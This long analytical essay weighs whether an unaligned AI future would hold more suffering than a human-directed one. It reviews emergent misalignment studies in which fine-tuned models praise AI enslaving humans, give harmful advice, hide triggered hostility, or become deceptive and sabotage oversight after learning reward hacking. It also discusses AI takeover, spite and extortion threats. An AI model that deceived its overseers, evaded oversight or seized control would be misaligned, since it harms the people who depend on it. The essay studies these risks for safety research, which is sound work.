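Some philosophers think rational people must have precise probabilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues for this with a version of the Dutch book argument, which evaluates beliefs by the bets they lead people to accept or refuse. Suppose a bookmaker offers two bets on whether the unaligned future would contain more suffering. The first pays $15 if it would and loses $10 if it wouldn't. The second pays $15 if it wouldn't and loses $10 if it would. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But someone whose probability ranges from 10% to 80% may refuse both bets, and so miss this profit,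 because each bet loses money on average at one end of the range.

DiGiovanni responds that such arguments rely on a principle called decision-tree separability, which roughly requires people to treat each choice as if it stood alone. A person who knows that both bets are coming can plan to take both. Even if Elga is right, the argument shows only that people should have a precise probability, not which one. Two people with different precise probabilities could still disagree about which future is worse.

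Forecasting records seem more relevant. Gregory Lewis, another critic, points out that good forecasters make precise estimates on hard geopolitical questions and do better than chance. He thinks similar reasoning should give better-than-nothing guesses about which actions are best. DiGiovanni answers that nobody has direct evidence that this skill carries over to the far future, where there is no feedback and biases could make intuitions systematically wrong. Tomasik's table supports DiGiovanni. Its result can depend on whether the chance that people run enormous numbers of cruel simulations is 1% or 0.5%, and no forecaster has a record on questions like that.

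But if this much doubt justifies suspending judgment about the distant future, it may be unclear why it wouldn't justify doing so about everything. Jim Buhler argues in *The Train to Arbitraryland* that it is unclear where people should stop trusting their best guess. DiGiovanni's test is whether the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Wandering blindly into a road is more dangerous than staying on the pavement under any reasonable way of filling them in. The comparison between Tomasik's two totals does depend on such choices, because halving one entry reverses it. But some comparisons between distant futures seem not to. For example, an AI trying to cause as much suffering as possible would almost certainly cause more than one trying to make paperclips.

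People who suspend judgment also need to avoid probability ranges that are too wide. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, criticizes the view that someone with no evidence should adopt the whole range from 0 to 1. In certain cases, this would prevent them from learning anything. If the range includes probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1, some of them will barely change however much evidence arrives, and the range will stay as wide as before. So someone who leaves the sign open has to argue for a moderate range and show that it allows either sign, rather than refuse to rule anything out.

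Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report on a competition that invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument and drew 76 essays. The judges, Andreas Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, gave prizes to three essays but withheld a larger award of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds.

In his winning essay, Elliott Thornley accepts imprecise probabilities and shows that we can still use them to rule out some actions. Suppose a donor has three options. Under one reasonable estimate, the first prevents 10 units of suffering and the second none, while under another the figures are reversed. The third, a compromise, prevents 4 units under both. Tossing a coin between the first two prevents 5 units on average whichever estimate is right, so the donor should not choose the compromise. Clifton liked the argument but thought it gave the remaining options little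 support, since each might look terrible under another estimate. The argument also leaves open which estimate is right, and so which future contains more suffering.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objects to the maximality rule in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*. Under that rule, a range of 1% to 4.9% gives a firm verdict in the example about historical worlds, but a range of 1% to 5.1% gives none. Vinding would let the strength of a preference vary by degrees. One of his suggested measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. A result of 0 means the midpoints are equal, and 1 means the ranges only just touch.

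With the factor-of-two ranges for Tomasik's figures, the midpoints are about 285 units for the human-directed future and 262 for the unaligned one. The measure is 0.06, a very slight lean towards the human-directed future being worse. Clifton objects to Vinding's approach, arguing that the ends of such ranges are too vague to support even a verdict of degree. If the plausible range for the valued simulations is 10 to 100 units instead of 50 to 200, the measure becomes −0.13 and the unaligned future looks slightly worse.

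## Would an unaligned AI resemble the people whose data trained it?

Much of the disagreement so far depends on what kind of mind an unaligned AI would have. Early writers mostly imagined something alien. On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes human values as an extremely narrow subset of all possible values. If so, an unaligned AI would probably have goals unrelated to people, and any suffering it caused would be a by-product.

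Today's language models first learn to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Developers then train them further, or fine-tune them, to act as helpful assistants. To predict a widow's letter or a gangster's threat, a model has to represent something of how widows and gangsters think. If such an AI escaped human direction, its goals might therefore resemble human goals, even if nobody intended them. Tomasik remarked in his essay on AI and future suffering that, in his experience, training data affects the performance of machine-learning systems more than the choice of algorithm does. Training data may also matter more for an AI's character.

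Four types of unaligned AI would treat minds quite differently:

| Type of unaligned AI | How many minds it would want | How like ours they would be | What restrains it from causing pain | Could it want pain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer of something inert, such as paperclips | Only those useful for science, planning and defence | Only as far as the work requires | Cost | Only as a means |
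| Alien AI whose goal needs constant computation, such as proving theorems | None for their own sake, but perhaps many as parts of the computation | Probably not very | Cost | Only as a means |
| Human-trained AI with distorted values | Possibly as many as it could run | Very | Some compassion, perhaps misdirected | Probably not for its own sake, but it might think some pain deserved |
| Human-trained AI with hostile traits | Anything from its existing enemies to vast numbers of new victims | Very, if it wants victims it can understand | Cost, and any compassion that survives | Yes |

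An AI that wanted to prove ever harder theorems would need something like mathematicians for as long as it had energy, unlike a paperclip maximizer that had finished its factories. But some endless computations don't need a mind. An AI that wanted more digits of pi could run one simple program forever, and few people would expect that program to suffer.

The third type includes near misses as well as AIs with milder distortions. The fourth differs from all the others because suffering could be its aim. An AI with that aim would have a reason to choose minds that suffer, even if pain were useless to a machine and painless minds took fewer resources to run.

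### Hostility from narrow training

In their 2025 paper "Emergent Misalignment", Jan Betley and colleagues found that a language model could become broadly hostile after training on a narrow task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. When they asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or acted deceptively.

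According to a Japanese-language summary by Nature Asia (2026) of the team's later paper in *Nature*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions. Across the models the team tested, the rate of misaligned answers reached 50% in some cases.

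The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model apparently learned less from the code than from what the code implied about an assistant who would give it to an unsuspecting user. In another test, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. The model became hostile only with the trigger, so someone who did not know the trigger would have missed the problem.

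Other kinds of data have similar effects. Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on over a thousand examples of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in harmless tasks such as writing poetry. One model then produced fantasies about a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. After Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, it gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time.

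These percentages do not measure how often an AI would want people to suffer. All the fine-tuned models in the original experiment were inconsistent and sometimes behaved well. Wanting to rule people is different from wanting to hurt them, and many of the bad answers involved neither. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a follow-up at OpenAI, counted any answer that promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one of the study's models suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

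They also trained a model that cheated on real coding problems, which is closer to what might go wrong at an AI company. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Ordinary training may therefore be more likely to produce dishonesty than cruelty. A dishonest AI could still take control, but it would not necessarily want anyone to suffer afterwards.

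### Characters learned from text

Wang and colleagues think narrow training has broad effects because models learn many characters, or personas, from text. A model trained to give bad advice can do so more easily by acting like a character who would give it. Training strengthens that character, so the model also shows the character's other traits.

To test this, they used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They compared GPT-4o before and after bad training, picked the 1,000 of 2.1 million features whose activity had risen most, and kept the ten that most affected misalignment. The strongest responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original model made it answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Some reasoning models also wrote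 about a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

Training on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of the hostility, and correct health advice worked almost as well. This is encouraging while people can still retrain the model, but it would not help after a takeover, and a much more capable AI might hide its hostility before then. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was a fairly easy case, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was and had caused it with a short period of training.

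In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated what kind of text such characters come from. They studied four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. When they strengthened a single feature in the largest model, it gave misaligned answers 62% of the time. They then searched a million web pages for the ones that most strongly activated the harmful features. Many of these were about villains, domination and coercion.

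Training the models on those pages did not reliably make them hostile. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. But training on questions and answers that another AI wrote from the same material raised the rate to as much as 10.8%. In the largest model the rate reached 10.4%, compared with 4% for questions and answers based on random pages. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role. If so, an AI can learn a lot about villains without acting like one, unless something leads it to treat the villain as itself. The study cannot show that the pages created the harmful features, because the models' original training data are secret and the team did not train new models without such pages.

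Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before narrow training helped predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. This is another sign that the traits partly exist before that training.

Harmful traits can also come from characters who are mostly pleasant. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking becomes insulting, and the helper gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice after 0.9% of insults. When one user asked about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, the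 trained model first gave safe advice, then recommended bypassing the breaker after the user insulted it.

The motive for this behavior is hard to infer, even though it looks like revenge. A second model, Kimi K2.6, sometimes gave harmful advice after an insult even without the special training. The researchers read some of these conversations and concluded that the model was probably deferring to the user, because it treated the insult as a rejection of its earlier, safer advice.

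In other experiments, the assistant copied characters who resembled it more often than characters who did not. When helpful characters often talked about bees and dismissive ones about crows, the assistant began talking about bees. A helpful AI may therefore learn less cruelty from villains than one might fear. But many likeable heroes in fiction take revenge, and the AI might learn vengefulness from them. These experiments do not show how often this would happen in normal training, where vengeful stories are mixed with forgiving ones and much other text.

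### Whether an AI could enjoy suffering

In people, unpleasant traits tend to occur together. For *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 318 people personality tests and behavioural tasks to study narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others). They found that inappropriate emotional reactions to others, such as joy at someone's pain, were central to the connection between the three. When they fine-tuned language models on as few as 36 items from personality questionnaires, the models' behaviour on other tests shifted in ways that closely resembled the behaviour of the antisocial people.

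If AIs inherit these clusters, training that rewards manipulation could also bring out pleasure in other people's pain. However, a model that answers a questionnaire like a psychopath might only be imitating one. A prompt in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) defines an evil character as manipulative, deceptive, hateful and satisfied by human pain, so text written in that character's voice does not isolate sadism from the other traits.

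In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to play a sadist. Its reply described its victims' whimpers as a symphony. When the researchers shifted the model's internal activity towards its usual assistant character, it offered general information about sadism but declined to advise on becoming more sadistic. The model can evidently imitate a sadist, but this doesn't show whether an AI acting on its own would ever prefer that someone suffer.

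Future AIs may also be less like human characters than today's AIs are. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026), Niels Warncke describes the assistant as roughly a recombination of characters from the text the model was first trained on. A footnote adds that this is less likely to hold when training rewards correct solutions to checkable problems than when it teaches models to follow instructions. A commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A case for model persona research* (2025) thinks current models already have a central character somewhat unlike those in their data, though they can still play others. If developers increasingly rely on rewards for solving problems, a superintelligence might end up closer to the alien AIs of the early literature, even though its training started with human text.

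### How an AI could become spiteful

The Center on Long-Term Risk would prefer a misaligned AI to be indifferent to people rather than malicious. Its earlier experimental programme focused on suffering caused by conflict. Its 2026 agenda adds motives for causing suffering outside conflict, including spite, sadism and a desire to punish. In a mid-2026 update, it announced that this work would focus on malevolent personas.

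*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. Sadism is slightly different, because a sadist wants others to suffer. Destroying a rival's project might satisfy a spiteful AI, but a sadistic AI needs minds that can suffer and has a reason to create more if there are too few.

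Macé and colleagues consider unconditional spite, a general wish to do others great harm, rare among humans. But the desire to punish wrongdoers is everywhere, and hostility to outsiders is common enough to have contributed to many genocides. An AI that learned spite from people would therefore be more likely to become vengeful or prejudiced than to hate everyone. Vengeance or prejudice could still be terrible. Tomasik points out that many Christians and Muslims have regarded eternal torture as just, and an AI could read plenty of defences of this belief. He also saw many progressives online take pleasure in the personal misfortunes of members of the Trump administration, and language models learn from that sort of text.

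Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could produce spite, and not all of them need human data:

- **Imitation.** An AI that copies people who retaliate even when it does not benefit them may learn to value retaliation.
- **Competition.** If developers keep whichever AI scores highest, harming a rival works as well as improving. An AI with 10 points can beat one with 12 by gaining three points or by making the other lose three.
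- **Commitment.** An AI that others believe would fight at great cost to itself may get its way more often, so training could favour one that really would.
- **Faulty generalization.** An AI might learn to punish cheaters in training and then punish people far too harshly elsewhere.

Competition and commitment could make even an alien AI spiteful. It might care about nothing human and still want to hurt its rivals because doing so had always benefited it. The second and fourth rows of the table are therefore less distinct than they look.

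Whether early spite would last depends on how goals form. Early habits may become a goal, which the AI then protects by behaving well in training. A spiteful habit from human text or an early contest could then survive anything developers did later. Alternatively, early habits may disappear, leaving the AI with goals that depend on what training finally rewards and what is easiest to learn. Human text would then probably matter less, and the design of the last stages of training would matter more. Macé and colleagues are not confident that anyone can reduce spite in an AI that ends up misaligned, but they do not think current knowledge rules it out.

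### Compassion or cruelty

The same human data could make an unaligned AI kinder than a paperclip maximizer. People write a lot about sympathy, and models learn from that writing too. Vetter and colleagues found that bad training had weakened features associated with empathetic language and safety. Strengthening some of the weakened features restored good behaviour. In one model, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misaligned answers from 27.5% to about 1%. So the models had learned both decent and hostile characters, and fairly small changes could bring out either.

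There is also some evidence that models act on moral preferences nobody asked them to apply. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues found that models shifted their answers to practical questions towards morally good outcomes, often without disclosing it. If a superintelligence kept such a preference, it might give up something to spare its workers pain.

Tomasik thinks basic human instincts would stop most people from wanting as much suffering as possible, whereas an AI without those instincts could make a catastrophic error. An AI trained on human data might partly acquire them. But it would have learned about them from text, without having had a childhood, parents or a body, and nobody knows whether instincts acquired this way would last when the AI becomes far more powerful.

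An AI could also copy humans' narrow moral circle. It might learn to be gentle with humans and pets while caring little about the processes running in its own data centres.

Human data could also give an AI more reasons to create minds. *Value Leakage* found that models favoured some human leisure activities over others, which suggests that they pick up tastes as well as morals. An AI with human tastes might want company, drama or inhabited worlds to explore. Total suffering could then rise even if each mind were treated better, as it could in a human-directed future.

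The AIs that take control may not be typical either. An AI that had learned ordinary decency might be less likely to seize power, so the AIs that did seize it would tend to be ones that lacked decency. The usual kindness of today's assistants is therefore weaker evidence that an unaligned AI would be kind, although a compassionate AI might also take over because it thought it could help.

### Why rare hostility could matter

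Compassion can remove, at most, the suffering that an indifferent AI would have caused. Hostility could add far more than that. Suppose an indifferent AI would cause 100 units of suffering. Human training usually makes the AI kind enough to reduce this to 20, but with probability *h* it produces a hostile AI that causes 100,000. The expected suffering is

20(1 − *h*) + 100,000*h*

This equals 100 when *h* is about 0.08%, or one in 1,250. If *h* is higher, human training makes things worse in expectation, even though it makes them much better more than 99% of the time. If the hostile AI would cause only 1,000 units, human training makes things worse in expectation only when *h* exceeds about 8%.

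The extent of the hostility is therefore as important as its probability. An AI that wanted revenge on everyone now alive would have about eight billion victims. The indifferent AI in the earlier illustration, running simulations on a single star, produced 10^16 suffering minds, over a million times as many. For hostility to dominate the comparison, the AI would probably have to create new victims, copy the ones it had or make their suffering extremely intense and long. A sadistic AI would have a reason to do this, but one with a grudge against particular people might not.

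No experiment has yet estimated *h*. The 16% and 20% figures describe answers from models that researchers deliberately trained on bad examples. The scenario behind *h* requires a hostile trait to arise, escape notice, survive further training and become a lasting goal in an AI that takes control. Each step lowers the probability, but the threshold of one in 1,250 is low, and nobody can yet show that the probability is below it.

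Human-directed futures contain hostile people too. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann wrote in 2020 that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes. Tomasik's made-up figures include 15 units of suffering from human sadists but no entry for sadism in an unaligned AI. Adding 20 units for it would make the unaligned future the worse of the two in his estimate. An AI in sole control would be accountable to nobody, unlike a human sadist, who usually has to live among people who object.

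## Conflict, threats and punishment in each future

An AI that isn't spiteful might still cause suffering on purpose. For example, it might threaten to torture someone to win a concession, and then carry out the threat when the other side refuses. An indifferent AI causes suffering only where it is useful for something else, but a threatener has a reason to choose the worst thing it can do, because a threat works better the more the target dreads it. The Center on Long-Term Risk believes that several kinds of deliberately caused suffering are among the largest s-risks in expectation. If so, the comparison between aligned and unaligned futures depends partly on which has more conflict and on what the parties threaten each other with.

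### Why capable agents fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so two capable agents should be able to find a deal they both prefer. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, presents an example from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries claim a territory they cannot divide. Say it is worth 100 to each, the first country has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 20. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to the first country and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to the second. If they instead simulate the war on a computer they both trust, and give the territory to the simulated winner, the expected values rise to 60 and 40. (The simulation would have to leave out soldiers detailed enough to suffer. A lottery with the same odds would also work.)

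Such deals can fail because each side knows things the other does not. If both countries privately believe they have a 75% chance of winning, each expects 55 from war, and no lottery for a prize worth 100 gives both of them that much. Sharing what they know might bring their estimates together, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so neither can simply believe the other. More destructive weapons can make a deal possible again, because an even lottery satisfies both sides if war costs each of them 25 or more. Clifton cites a related result by Fey and Ramsay, whose model allows a peaceful settlement only if war is costly enough.

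A deal can also fail because one side doesn't trust the other to keep it. An AI might offer to leave people in control of half the world's computers, but be strong enough in ten years to take that half too. Even if its promise is sincere, people who doubt it have a reason to attack while they can still win. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that problems with information and commitment are especially likely between people and AIs. AI capabilities are hard to measure, people cannot interpret an AI's internal workings, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

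Advanced AIs might make their promises believable by letting others inspect their code, or by building successors that cannot break an agreement. But the same methods would let them make threats they cannot take back. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each build a successor that will always demand 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done so.

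This resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, unless the other has just done the same. Clifton notes that letting the drivers see each other more clearly could raise or lower the risk of a crash. They would be less likely to throw away their wheels at the same moment, but a driver has no reason to throw away the wheel unless the other can see it.

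### Threats that target compassion

In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice threatens to spend $500 to destroy everything Bob owns unless he pays her $1,000. If Bob refuses, Alice gains nothing by carrying out the threat, so he might expect her not to. Clifton discusses several reasons the threat could still be credible. Alice may want a reputation for keeping her word, or she may have made herself unable to back down. In experiments, people also regularly give up money to punish someone who offers them an unfair split, and AIs that learn from people or compete with other agents in training might do the same.

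In Clifton's own threat game, the target's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Threatener makes the threat | Threatener does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Target refuses | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

If *q* is the chance that the target gives in, a threatener that gains 5 when the target gives in and loses 2 when it carries out the threat has an expected gain of 5*q* − 2(1 − *q*). This is positive when *q* is more than 2/7, or about 29%. If the target gives in 70% of the time, the threatener gains 2.9 on average. In the other 30% of cases, it carries out the threat, and both sides end up worse off than if it had never made it.

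The −10 stands for an outcome the target badly wants to avoid. For a paperclip maximizer, that could be a rival melting down its paperclips, which hurts nobody. For an AI that cares about suffering, it could be a rival filling a planet's worth of computers with minds in agony, created only because the target cares about them. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a similar danger for an AI that has learned human preferences and controls valuable resources. Another AI might threaten to violate those preferences as effectively as it can, for example by killing people. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

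Compassion also makes an agent less willing to carry out such a threat. If the threatener in Clifton's game minded the suffering as much as the target does, a refusal would cost it 12 instead of 2, and the threat would pay only if the target gave in more than about 71% of the time. The danger therefore depends on who shares the world:

| AIs sharing the world | What a threat would target | What carrying it out costs the threatener |
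|---|---|---|
| Two indifferent AIs | Paperclips, factories or whatever else they value | Resources |
| Two AIs that care about everyone's suffering | Suffering | Resources, plus suffering it wants to prevent |
| One compassionate AI and one indifferent AI | Suffering, if the indifferent AI makes the threat | Resources |
| Two AIs that each care only about their own side's people | Suffering among the other side's people | Resources |

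A future with both a compassionate AI and an indifferent one may be the riskiest, because the indifferent AI would have no reason to avoid causing the suffering that the compassionate one has reason to fear. This could happen if some developers succeeded at alignment and others failed, so partial success might be worse in this respect than complete failure. Two rival states with obedient AIs could be nearly as dangerous if neither state cared about the other's citizens.

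An unaligned AI in sole control would have nobody to threaten or fear, at least until it met aliens. The same goes for a united humanity with one aligned AI. Clifton also thinks a single dominant actor seems safer at first, but warns that research on the balance of power between states complicates this. The struggle to become dominant could also cause terrible suffering.

Successful threats move resources without creating the threatened suffering, and both sides would rather avoid failed ones. But even rare failures could matter. If an AI threatened to create 10^20 minds in agony and had a one in a thousand chance of carrying this out, the expected number would be 10^17, ten times the number of suffering minds in the earlier illustration of simulations around a single star. The compassionate AI could commit itself never to give in, which would make threats pointless if everyone knew about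 it in time. But if the other AI had already committed itself to carrying out its threat, this policy would guarantee the threatened suffering.

### Surrogate goals

Baumann suggests giving an AI a surrogate goal, something harmless that it cares about in addition to its existing goals. In his example, Alice wants above all to stay alive, and Bob threatens to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, hoping that Bob will threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay him, because she does dread the sphere, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, the only result is a lump of platinum.

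In Clifton's version, the target appoints a representative that minds the surrogate harm exactly as much as the real one. The surrogate threat costs the threatener slightly less to carry out, 1.9 instead of 2. If the representative gives in 70% of the time, the averages are:

| | Threat against the true goal | Threat against the surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener's gain | 2.9 | 2.93 |
| Target's loss from giving in | 3.5 | 3.5 |
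| Target's loss when the threatener carries out the threat | 3 | 0 |

The threatener does slightly better by switching to the surrogate, so it has a reason to cooperate. The target still loses as much to extortion, but refusing no longer leads to real harm.

However, the threatener has to believe that the new goal is genuine. Baumann points out that Alice has a reason to hide it, because anyone who learns of it can threaten her with it. The surrogate must also stay about as easy to threaten as the real goal. If platinum became very cheap, Alice might face more threats, and if it became scarce, Bob might go back to threatening her life. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is. Bob might also raise the stakes by threatening both to kill her and to make the sphere. Baumann would therefore make the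 surrogate harm grow with the size of the sphere, so that Bob could raise the stakes by making a bigger one.

Yudkowsky objected that an AI would remove decoy goals when designing its successor. Baumann replies that the AI could value keeping its modified goals for their own sake, though he admits it is unclear how to build this in. Clifton adds that an AI might adopt a second decoy to protect the first, then a third to protect the second. Each would have to be more attractive to threaten than the last, so the AI might give away far more than with just one.

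Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models the surrogate goal of preventing others from burning money. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn its own money instead. They wanted the models to give in equally often to both kinds of threat.

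Explaining surrogate goals in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, as did a three-step procedure in which the model checked for a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary threat, and answered the translation in a fresh context that did not mention surrogate goals. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 test situations where money might burn without anyone making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuned models.

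These results come from fairly old models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which faced one threatener at a time and could only give in or refuse. The experiment also tested only the target's behaviour. A threatener might not believe in the surrogate goal, or might see no reason to threaten it instead, and Baumann expects these problems to account for much of the difficulty.

### Agreements that make conflict less harmful

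A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Surrogate goals and Powell's simulated war are both examples. The parties can keep making the same demands, so nobody has to accept a weaker position or agree on what would be fair, but a failure to agree does less damage.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how this can work in a version of Chicken. A crash costs each driver 9. If one driver dares and the other swerves, they get 5 and 1, and if both swerve, they get 3 each. One driver can also concede, which gives the pair more in total but leaves that driver with nothing, so it never happens without compensation. The drivers agree to write their moves on paper, then act and pay each other according to what they wrote, so that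 every original payoff *v* becomes

0.5*v* + 2.5

Each driver now loses only 2 in a crash on paper, and every other result is at least as good as before. Since all the payoffs change by the same formula, the drivers still have the same reasons to dare or swerve.

The drivers could give the paper crash a payoff of −2 in at least two ways. They could really crash 5 times in 12 and both swerve the rest of the time, or they could always swerve and each destroy 5 units of their own wealth, a kind of commitment Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study. The drivers would value these equally, but someone trying to reduce suffering would much prefer that they destroy wealth. A safe Pareto improvement is only guaranteed to be safe for the parties to the agreement, so its details still matter to people outside it.

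Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested 50,000 random two-player games at each of several sizes. Letting the players pay each other made these improvements considerably more common and more valuable. It also tended to make choosing an improvement harder, because the players could argue over how to share the gains. In theory, improvements exist in almost every game that is not purely competitive if the players can sell an outsider a contract that pays out when they do badly, though two AIs dividing a galaxy might have no such outsider.

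*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria (2025)* extends the idea to someone who chooses which game other people will play. A government might use it to choose rules for negotiations between AIs without predicting how they would negotiate.

An agent might refuse a safe Pareto improvement because it fears that making conflict less harmful will make the other side bolder. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) examine this problem in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, using programs that can read each other's code. For example, two people might use such programs to schedule a meeting. One prefers slot 1 and the other slot 2, but both would rather meet in slot 3 than not at all. If their programs demand different slots, they don't meet. But if each program can detect that the demands clash and that the other is willing to renegotiate, both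 can switch to slot 3.

The paper proves that each side expects to do at least as well by being willing to renegotiate as by refusing, assuming that each program can inspect the other precisely and does not expect punishment for offering to renegotiate. Each side is then guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it could get from any outcome that wastes nothing, so neither ends up worse off than if it had conceded completely.

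DiGiovanni's agenda treats such assumptions as open problems. Agents might demand more because they expect failed bargaining to do less harm, or insist on different improvements and so restart the dispute. Developers could also accidentally rule out such improvements. If they forbade an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely.

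Indifferent AIs would also benefit from avoiding conflict, so they would not need compassion to accept such an agreement. If these methods work, they could remove much of the danger specific to a world shared by compassionate and indifferent AIs.

### Retribution, sadism and malevolent rulers

Some people want others to suffer even without gaining anything from it. DiGiovanni notes in his beginner's guide that many feel wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. Because this feeling has appeared throughout history, he thinks it is relatively likely to last into the long-term future unless people argue against it.

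Digital minds would remove some of the limits on punishment. A human prisoner under torture eventually dies, but a digital prisoner could suffer for millions of years, and a ruler could make a billion copies of that prisoner. People who believe in eternal torment might one day be able to build something close to it. Most of them leave such punishment to God, and their religions also praise mercy, so belief in hell is weak evidence that someone would create one. The belief might still make people slower to object if a ruler did.

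A smaller number of people enjoy cruelty. Sadism tends to accompany traits such as Machiavellianism, so DiGiovanni suggests that people who want others to suffer may be unusually inclined to seek power and unusually good at manipulating others to get it. The same concern motivates Althaus and Baumann's 2020 work on malevolent rulers. Fanatical rulers are a related danger. They may not enjoy others' pain but feel certain that their cause justifies it, and they can win over millions of people who would never hurt anyone for fun.

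An unaligned AI would take power away from all these people, while an aligned AI would obey whichever of them directed it. DiGiovanni warns that progress in alignment could help malevolent people control a very powerful technology. Past dictators depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, and a dictator's successors often changed course after he died. Obedient AIs would not refuse, and they could keep enforcing a dead ruler's orders indefinitely.

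Supporters of alignment can reply that institutions restrain such people. Elections and courts remove some of them from power, and governments could require several people to approve an AI's most important instructions. Developers could train AIs to refuse to torture anyone, whoever gives the order. Althaus and Baumann suggested developing hard-to-fake tests of malevolent traits for people seeking power. DiGiovanni thinks that preventing harm by malevolent humans may be easier than predictably influencing AIs, because AIs' behavior might be much harder to model. These are good reasons to expect that most leaders won't be sadists, but they are less reassuring about a leader who uses AI to take over the courts and the army before anyone can respond.

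If a sadistic ruler and a sadistic AI would cause equal suffering, alignment reduces expected suffering from sadism only when a sadist is less likely to direct an aligned AI than an unaligned AI is to be sadistic. Nobody has a good estimate of either probability. The desire for retribution is harder for institutions to restrain than sadism, because voters and judges share it. But an AI trained on human writing could also learn this desire, so it is a risk in both futures.

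### War between colonies

The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that colonizing space would probably lead to catastrophic wars. Settlers on different worlds would grow so different in biology, culture and ideology that they could hardly understand one another. No central government could keep the peace, because its messages and forces would take years or centuries to arrive. Each civilization would fear a surprise attack with enormously destructive weapons, which would give it a reason to strike first.

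Distance would worsen the problems with information and trust that Clifton describes. Two colonies ten light years apart would each see the other as it had been ten years earlier, and would wait twenty years for the answer to a question. Neither could be sure that the other was keeping a promise to disarm. But distance would also make war less attractive. An invasion fleet would take more than ten years to arrive, and the winner would struggle to govern what it had conquered.

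The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in 2019. He agreed that planners should take suffering risks into account, but found Torres's picture of a war of all against all largely flawed. He considers space colonization humanity's only long-term option, and worries that taking arguments like Torres's too seriously could delay or prevent a flourishing future. That concern does not show that colonization would involve less suffering than Torres fears. Torres's argument also has a gap, because a war that killed everyone in a colony at once might add little suffering, much less than long occupations, reprisals and threats that the parties carried out.

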